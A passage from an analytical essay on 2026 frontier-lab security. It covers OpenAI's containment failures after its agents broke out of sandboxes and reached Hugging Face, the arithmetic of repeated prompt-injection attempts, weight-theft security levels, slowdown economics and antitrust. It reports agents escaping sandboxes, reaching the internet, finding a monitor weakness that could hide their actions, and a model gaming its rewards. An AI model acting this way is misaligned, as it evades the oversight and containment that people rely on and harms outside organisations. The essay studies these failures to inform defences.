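Shutting everything down is difficult, which is why the Australian guidance tells operators to test their emergency procedures. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the evening of July 19 and had blocked new ones by the next day. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found and stopped one more version of the model. In August the company was still building a tool that could halt every run of a given kind at once.

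Disclosure can also protect people unaffected by a lab's agents. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security problem, but the developers had not released a new version. They did so after hearing from OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

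### Why a safeguard that usually works is not a fix

Even a low failure rate adds up over many tries. On the benchmark that Alderson criticised, prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time when attackers had 15 tries. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

(1 − *p*)^15 = 0.98

which gives *p* ≈ 0.00135, or about one success in 740 tries. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. It reaches about 13% after 100 tries, 50% after 515 and 74% after 1,000.

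Alderson's rough figure of 500 tries is about right for an even chance of success, but the 1 in 500 chance per attack that he also mentions is too high. At that rate, 15 tries would succeed about 3% of the time rather than 2%. If 15 tries succeed 2% of the time, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 515 tries but needs about 740 on average, because a few unlucky attackers need a great many.

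Real tries are probably not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer than 515. But the model might be easy to fool in 2% of the benchmark's situations and never fooled in the other 98%. In one of those 98%, more tries would achieve nothing, and the attacker would have to look for a different situation. The 2% figure alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

Conventional security has a much stricter standard. Alderson mentions attacks that recovered encryption keys by timing a computer's memory. Although these attacks needed hundreds of millions of measurements, manufacturers changed their hardware and software to stop them. He claims only that each repair should be complete, not that any whole system is perfectly secure.

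By this standard, revoking a stolen password is a fix, but training a model to be suspicious of strangers is not. The training is still useful because a lab can't list in advance every harmful thing an agent might do, so it will always depend partly on safeguards that usually work. It should use them to back up complete fixes, not to replace them. OpenAI concluded from the July attack that no single control is fully robust and that each security goal needs several independent controls.

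Security barriers can easily lose their independence. If two barriers depend on the same service, an agent that takes over that service gets past both. OpenAI now puts risky agents behind one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set around the whole cluster, so the second should still hold if the first fails.

### Google's error budget

Software companies have a well-known method for deciding how much failure to accept, called an error budget, which Google's engineers described in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The company sets a reliability target for a service, and the budget is the amount of failure that target allows. A target of 99.9% uptime, for example, allows 43.2 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Developers can keep releasing new versions while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, they release only urgent repairs until the service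 is back within its target.

Since new versions cause many outages, developers who want to release quickly have a reason to test carefully. The people responsible for reliability don't have to argue for caution each time, because both sides agreed on the target beforehand. A team that stays reliable can release faster. A stricter target slows everyone down, since 99.99% allows only 4.3 minutes of failure a month.

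A reliability target suited to a website gives absurd results for an AI lab. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July ended in a break-in. A target of 99.9%, which is the standard of a decent website, would have allowed 141, so Anthropic could have gone on as before.

A stricter target wouldn't solve the problem, because an error budget only works when failures are small and interchangeable. A website that goes down for ten minutes can still meet its target by staying up for the rest of the month, but a year without incidents wouldn't make up for a catastrophe at a lab. The only acceptable budget for catastrophes is zero, and a lab would learn it had exceeded that budget only when it was too late to stop.

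Rare failures are also hard to measure. After *n* runs without a failure, a lab can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one run in a million ends in a break-in, it would need about three million runs in a row without one. It would have to start again with each new model, because a more capable model may find a way out that the last one missed. The runs also count only if somebody would have noticed a break-in, and Anthropic went months without noticing one.

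The idea works better for near misses. A lab could count tests that started with the wrong network settings, severe alerts that nobody resolved within 30 minutes, or sandbox escapes that a second barrier caught. These are common enough to count, and the lab could pause new runs when the monthly total exceeds an agreed limit. Staff would then have a reason not to record them, so the count should come from automatic logs or an outsider. A low count would still be weak evidence about a model that is good at hiding what it does.

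### Protecting the weights from theft

In 2024 Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a scale for weight security in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of its five levels corresponds to the strongest attacker that a lab could probably keep out:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who attack whatever looks easy;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable states;
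5. those states' highest-priority operations.

The RAND team urged labs to keep copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems and to let fewer people access them. It thought labs could not reach the fifth level then and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

Some defences against theft exploit the size of the weights. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and a lab limits the data leaving its secure network to one megabit per second. Copying the weights out would take about 93 days, which gives the lab plenty of time to notice. The same limit would do almost nothing to contain an agent, because a password it stole would be only a few dozen characters long.

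When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard that it said should stop most non-state attackers. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. It roughly matches RAND's third security level but falls short of it on insiders.

By April 2026 Anthropic had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It has since reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold the weights. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* still lists protection against theft as an area where it must improve "quickly and dramatically", and Amodei gave weight security as a main reason for the delay to pretraining in November. OpenAI says it is adding controls on access to weights. After the July attack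 it moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys.

These statements don't place either company at RAND's fourth or fifth level. The labs probably fall furthest short of what they need in defending against theft by a determined state. Outsiders can also see least of these defences, because describing them in detail would help thieves.

RAND also designed its scale with human attackers in mind. An agent with as much access as those that broke into OpenAI's own systems on July 19 is like a dishonest employee, except that thousands of copies can look for a way in at once. Anthropic now lists its own models hacking out of its systems as a risk alongside theft, so work on containment also protects the weights.

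### How far the reforms have got

By their own accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted many of the basic precautions since July:

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No live internet in frontier training; some evaluations may still need it | No internet by default in cyber tests, with exceptions |
| Monitoring | Compulsory for tool-using training and tests of its strongest models | In place for internal cyber tests and riskier training |
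| Stopping a run | Staff pause after 30 minutes of doubt about a severe alert; automatic shutdown still to come | The monitor blocks the action and ends the task |
| Reviewing environments | Teams of agents try to break out | Models probe the sandbox; repaired training environments need new approval |
| Access to weights | Further controls under way | Fewer accounts with standing access |

The companies sometimes make announced reforms sound finished. In its August technical report, OpenAI listed its security reforms under "Changes made", but said it "is developing" several of them. Anthropic said in August that some high-risk training environments would stay closed until staff had reviewed them by hand, and that others were waiting for a newer monitor.

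*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, by October, OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The tests came after the August reforms and the September leak. Agents still escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses they found.

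The company also says that its agents found no way onto the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). This doesn't rule out a route that takes effort, or one that the monitors would detect but staff might not close in time. Still, by publishing such findings, the company is doing what practitioners had asked for.

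Outside checks on the labs fall well short of what secure operation requires. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses at OpenAI. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Anthropic said in August that it was planning an independent review of its incidents with METR.

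Independent ratings don't show whether a lab's systems are secure in practice. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C in its AI Safety Index. It bases the grades on public documents and companies' survey answers. The grades are useful for comparing policies, but nobody could have learned from them that a test network was open to the internet.

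The lack of an outside check matters because a lab can have a good safeguard and fail to use it everywhere its models run. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for the next eleven months the filters did not run on conversations with contractors. OpenAI's monitors worked but didn't cover the July tests. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic worked across the company to harden its systems but, by its own admission, overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside testers ran. A complete list of the places where a lab's models run would be a modest addition to the precautions, and might have prevented more trouble than any of the others.

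Anthropic says that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in its incidents. It has since added tests aimed at such behaviour, including a faulty exercise that has no permitted solution, but still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release. Better operations can only partly make up for this, by limiting what a model does after an audit has missed something.

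The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem to the labs, though it doesn't compete to release products. After agents in its tests acted against real people, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. On October 1, about eight weeks after reporting the incident, it announced that it could resume most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre helped, and the institute describes these changes as only the first phase. Eight weeks is a rough guide to how long basic repairs take when an organisation prioritises them, though a frontier lab has far more staff and far more to secure.

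### What the work costs

OpenAI writes that its security work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but it puts no figure on either. Anthropic is more specific about staff and time. It moved about 150 product engineers, rotated researchers out of training work, and stopped developing most new product features. It froze changes to training environments for a month, but not training itself. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards.

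Much of this work only has to be done once. After a lab has rebuilt its sandboxes, its engineers can return to other projects. The rest will continue for as long as the lab trains models. OpenAI has reserved what it calls "substantial compute" for attacking its own defences, and is spending significantly more on monitors that read its agents' reasoning. Chips used for this aren't available for training or experiments. Staff also have to keep the offline web up to date and respond to alerts at all hours.

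The labs hope that AI will take over much of the work. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that safeguards grow stronger as capabilities do. Its October exercise offers some support for this, since the agents found flaws that its engineers had missed. But the models that look for flaws are closely related to the ones they are meant to contain, and may share their blind spots or their tendency to bend the rules. If labs rely on them, people will still have to check their work, which will limit how much time the models save.

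## Whether a lab can slow down while its rivals do not

A lab gives up more by waiting if its rivals keep working. In his September essay, Amodei says that labs could gain time through a coordinated slowdown "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", but he does not say this of a lab that slows down alone.

Even if every lab wants all of them to slow down, the first to do so may lose out to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July staff letter, thinks people will survive only if labs coordinate to slow the race.

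The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma may be slightly too gloomy. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would break that deal, because it would do better by continuing even if every other lab had stopped. If Anthropic meant what it said, its position is closer to an assurance game, in which a player cooperates once it is confident that the others will. Labs need a way to check on one another in either game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they also need penalties. According to Fortune (2026), the staff letter asked for tools that could both verify that a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

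### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

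A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

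*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

Take µ = 1, which means that a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions. Two teams with full enmity choose *s* = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

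| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more information about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble.

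This seems to count against publishing measures of progress, which OpenAI has asked other labs to do. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and a lab needs information about a rival to check that it is keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, joint projects and mergers as ways out of the race.

The directions of the model's effects are more believable than their sizes, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, while real labs release several AI models a year. It also assumes that precautions never save a team time, but a real lab can lose weeks to an accident that a precaution would have prevented.

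One of the formulas is useful for judging real labs because it makes the leader's caution depend heavily on the size of its lead. When all the teams know each other's capability, the leading team sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team that leads by 0.3 takes 30% of full precautions.

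### How far ahead the leaders are

American labs are close together in capability. On Epoch AI's capabilities index for spring 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, OpenAI led Google by a little over two months, Anthropic by nearly three and Meta by between three and four. The margin of error on OpenAI's score, 155.8 to 167.5, includes Google's and Anthropic's scores. These figures fit Amodei's summary that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The figures leave out models that a lab keeps to itself, as Anthropic did for months with Mythos.

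Chinese labs are further behind. Epoch AI found that they trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a gap of between four and 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

Then in July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought it had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lead, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. That was probably premature, since UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the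 newest frontier models at cyberattacks, the skill that matters most after this summer's break-ins. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at up to nine months.

By some measures, the gap between US and Chinese AI appears very small. Stanford University said in its AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed", since Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year.

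In April, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, only 5% below OpenAI's best. But at 14 points a year, that gap equals more than six months of progress.

Even a gap measured in months depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that labs release models in jumps, so a trailing model rarely matches an earlier one exactly. Kimi K2.6 came out five months after Google's slightly stronger Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and more than eight months after the slightly weaker GPT-5 (August 2025), so the gap depends on which model is used for comparison. scaling01 prefers to fit one line to the US models' scores and another to the Chinese models' scores, then compare the lines.

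According to Epoch, models whose weights anyone can download have been an average of four months behind the best private models since January 2026. Many of the leading downloadable models are Chinese, so this gap partly overlaps with the lag of Chinese models. But it matters for a different reason: nobody can impose a waiting period on people who run a downloaded model themselves.

### What six weeks cost

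If Anthropic had a four-month lead when it put off pretraining in November, and the delay set it back the full six weeks, it lost about 34% of that lead. On Epoch's trend, that is 1.6 points out of 4.7. Two more delays of the same length would eliminate the lead.

Anthropic lost less time than this because its other research continued. Amodei expects smaller experiments to make up for some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If they recover half, the delay uses up 17% of the lead. On Lifland's estimate of two or three days, it uses up only about 2%, which is hard to square with Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial". A delay that barely sets a company back also achieves little, so a company can't truthfully claim that its delay was both a large sacrifice and painless.

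Each week of delay puts a lab further behind when its rivals are improving faster. Ortutay reported that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If rivals have sped up equally, a lab that loses six weeks falls 3.2 points behind instead of 1.6.

The longer waits that Amodei wants would be much harder for one lab to bear alone. If waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research delayed a lab's progress by the same amount, the lab would lose between half and three quarters of a four-month lead. This helps explain why Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait on its own and wants a law to require the longer ones.

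### Rivals who keep going

Amodei's plan needs the cooperation of other companies and at least two governments. Most of the companies have said more in support of it than they have done, and the governments were unreceptive.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. Hassabis had supported Amodei's proposal in September, so critics took the releases as a sign that Google was exploiting its rivals' caution. The releases are weak evidence of that, because they show little about how fast Google is doing research, and Anthropic also kept putting new models on sale, including two on November 9.

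Mark Zuckerberg doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had held back its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). A company can delay a launch without anyone's agreement. This protects customers from a bad product but does not slow the race to build the next one.

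President Trump objects to slowing down because of China. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". Governments also have a financial reason to hesitate. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI.

Beijing also rejected the calls for a slowdown. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed them as fearmongering, and Beijing said they came from a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance. Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for these accusations. He says in his essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and he wants to negotiate with China while still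 denying it advanced chips. Beijing may reasonably suspect that his safety arguments serve the chip policy. But that suspicion doesn't show that faster AI would be safe for China, whose companies and hospitals are as easy to hack as anyone's.

John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that limits adopted by individual companies or countries won't hold until China, the United States and the major labs join the same talks. Like some of the experts Fortune mentions, he compares the problem to nuclear arms, which rival powers eventually agreed to limit.

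### Competition law

Even labs that trusted one another might be barred by US antitrust law from agreeing to pause, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal. The classic example is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

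The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends largely on how the labs design it. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a lab stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and tells the other labs. They then stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each lab decides for itself to pause under public pressure, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal pact could be automatically illegal. A version in which each lab signs separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another's products. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also help to prove that the labs had made an agreement.

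A court might not accept safety as a defence for a deal between labs to slow down. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hit people who had no part in the deal. But a lab's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

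The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by saying which safety agreements they would tolerate, and they have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Competition law is a good objection to private deals between labs, but a law that required every lab to stop at certain thresholds would largely solve the problem, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

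### Replies to the China objection

According to Amodei, American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, even if it set them back the full six weeks. Alberto and Mowshowitz both think the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. They are probably right about delays of this size.

Their argument is weaker for the amount of time Amodei actually wants. He hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than the whole American lead. If the United States took that time alone and China kept its present pace, Chinese labs would overtake American ones. The argument therefore depends on China slowing down too, by agreement or otherwise.

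Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz supports three bills that would tighten them. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier models and that democracies have far more of it. Recent events give this argument some support. Reuters reported in November that Zhipu AI had postponed releases for lack of chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Washington had by then tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. But DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence argues that Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls.

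Chinese labs might also slow down because American ones do. Many people believe they have progressed partly through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), though several leading Chinese labs deny it. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that if foreign models depend heavily on American ones, American labs could slow frontier development among themselves and keep their lead. mtslive calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign release derives from American models. This is worth measuring because the answer would considerably change how much a slowdown puts the American lead at risk. A follower that mainly copies can't get far past the leader, but one that mostly does its own research will keep going when the leader stops.

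Anthropic's defences against distillation complicate this reply. The better they work, the less Chinese progress depends on American models, and the less an American slowdown would hold it back. The defences may still be worth having, since a rival that can't copy American models probably advances more slowly anyway.

An agreement would do more to determine whether a lab can slow down than either chips or copying could. In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline lets each side warn the other about an escaped agent, and it could build some of the trust that lowers enmity in the racing model. But it doesn't limit what either side builds or let either side check on the other.

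The American government has also shown that it will slow a lab down. According to Fortune, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models entirely for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. The suspension stopped the use of finished models, not research, but it still hurt an American company during a race that Trump says the country must win.

### Who gains from a slowdown

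Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and published Amodei's second essay eleven days later. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company had already told investors in October that it had "recently" delayed a pretraining run by more than a month to protect its weights. The company presented the delay as a business risk before the listing and as an example of leadership afterwards. The post also points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one.

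The share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors apparently didn't regard six weeks as a serious loss. But the shares also joined a set of global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. The timing suggests an interest in publicity, though Tech Trenches concedes that it can't show that anyone planned the timing.

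Labs could also profit more directly from a slowdown. If every lab waited longer between models, each could sell its existing one for longer before paying to train a replacement, and would have less reason to cut prices. This is why agreements to limit output are suspect under competition law, and why Felstead wants any safety exemption to be narrow enough that labs can't use it to hide ordinary collusion.

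Rules can also shut out rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says such rules would let the established labs write the terms and, in Freedom Bunker's words, "close the club behind them". Government tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of two or three months are a modest expense for a company that has just raised $81 billion. A smaller lab trying to reach the frontier would have to pay about the same amount from a much smaller budget. Amodei's proposal would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small companies but not the few that might become competitors.

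In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, and believes he is sincere. But he thinks Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise them if they got in its way. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them, and evaluators invited by a lab lack that power. Karpf expects these evaluators to apply for jobs at the lab if they earn a fraction of what its staff earn. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

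Some of these criticisms weaken the argument for slowing down, while others weaken only Amodei's standing to make it. His interest in the outcome is a good reason to distrust anything that rests on his word, such as the dates and cost of the delay. METR's review supports part of what he says about acceleration, though Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the claim that competing labs skimp on safety rests on Amodei's word. Three academics modelled that claim eight years before Anthropic existed.

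Those who oppose a slowdown have interests too. Google sells models, and a president facing an election season has reasons to keep the stock market rising. A financial motive is not enough to refute an argument, since nearly every argument about AI is made by someone who has one.

Karpf's question about the remedy is still a good one. Even if Amodei is right about the danger, it doesn't follow that Anthropic should decide when its own safeguards are good enough or write the test its competitors have to pass.

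### Whether security work escapes the race

A lab can repair its own sandbox without a treaty, a rival's consent or an opinion from a competition lawyer. It also keeps much of the benefit of better security, because guarding its weights protects its own most valuable property. If it slows down alone, it loses ground to its rivals, while the whole world shares any gain in safety. This is a strong practical reason for starting with security.

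But the lab doesn't keep all the benefit, and how much it keeps depends on the kind of security. It has the strongest reason to keep its services running, because customers leave when services fail. It has less reason to protect its model weights. The lab would lose its lead if they were stolen, but outsiders would suffer if the thief used the model to attack them. It has the least reason to contain its models, because an escape mostly harms other people. In July, Hugging Face had to find OpenAI's agents and remove them. The attack embarrassed and delayed OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to prevent it if it had expected to pay for all the damage.

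This order of priorities fits what happened in 2026. The labs ran large commercial services fairly reliably, while some of their test networks were open to the internet. An incentive alone doesn't ensure that work gets done, but the labs probably neglected containment partly because it mostly protected people outside the labs. Making labs liable for what their agents do would make containment a higher priority.

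A lab that does security work thoroughly also slows down a little, whether or not it wants to, because the people and chips involved are no longer making models better. Besides reassigning engineers, Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software with its own, according to UA.News. These are the company's own figures, and the number of vulnerabilities means little without knowing how serious they were.

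In the racing model, precautions always slow a team down. Real security work sometimes makes up the time it takes, since a lab that prevents an escape doesn't have to stop training to deal with one. A careful lab might lose little ground to a careless one over a year, but it will probably be behind after six weeks. A lab that fears losing its lead this quarter may not wait a year to catch up. Competition therefore discourages security work too, though less than it discourages slowing down.

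### A lead that someone can steal

A lab that slows down carefully gives up part of its lead and relies on keeping the rest. If someone copies the weights of its best model, the lab loses the rest too, at least until it trains a better one.

Suppose a lab leads by *L* weeks and there is a probability *t* that a rival steals the weights. Treating a theft as the end of the lead, the lab can expect to keep

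(1 − *t*) × *L* weeks

A lab with a 17-week lead and a 50% chance of losing it to theft has an expected lead of 8.5 weeks. The 50% is made up, because nobody outside the labs knows the real figure. If the lab spends six weeks protecting its weights, its lead falls to 11 weeks, but its expected lead rises as long as the work cuts the chance of theft below about 23%. The delay is then worthwhile even for a lab that cares only about winning.

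With a 10% chance of theft, the lab can expect to keep 15.3 weeks of its lead without a delay and at most 11 with one. A delay can increase the lead the lab expects to keep only if the initial chance of theft is larger than the share of the lead that the delay uses up, which here is about a third. A lab with a smaller risk might still have another reason to wait, because a stolen model can do harm whoever is ahead, and the formula leaves that out.

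The formula also overstates what a thief gains. Stolen weights come without the researchers who made them or the chips needed to run many copies. Export controls on chips would therefore complement weight security by limiting how much a Chinese lab could do with a stolen model.

A careful slowdown can make theft more damaging. While a lab waits to use a new model in its research, the weights already exist and are worth stealing. A rival that copied them on the first day could immediately use the model to help develop its successor, while the lab that built it was still waiting.

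## What the labs' pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. The main cases, from July to November, were these:

| Lab | What it stopped or held back | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
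| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | September 20 to October 1 |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From September 28 |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations | From July 23 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Dates not given |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January at the earliest |

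Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which the lab scores a model's attempts at tasks. Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the two companies.

### OpenAI in August

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face break-in with a fairly narrow pause. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each project before letting it restart.

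On August 7 OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, because the model might have reached the level of cyberattack skill that the company calls critical. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

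The bigger announcement came on August 18, when OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It said it had used the time to harden its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research, and product work continued.

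Many Astra projects stayed paused until engineers could move them to upgraded environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because the pause had evidently interrupted some safety research too.

OpenAI's leaders gave two different explanations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued for slowing down. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), he wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He told reporters that no single event had led to the decision, and that researchers had seen varying degrees of misalignment as capabilities rose faster than they expected. But Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted that OpenAI already had tools for detecting what a model was trying to do, and had not applied them to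 the test that led to the break-in because it underestimated the model. The company could have corrected that oversight without slowing down.

On August 18 OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the large run. It restarted the run on August 28 under its new safety and security requirements, though it kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. A lab can close off a network route in ten days, but that is very little time to learn why a model misbehaves.

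OpenAI set these requirements and judged whether it had met them. The Financial Times had just reported that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models pose catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders in each risk area reported to its head of safety. Even if the denial is true, no independent party decided when the run could restart.

### The September pause and how it ended

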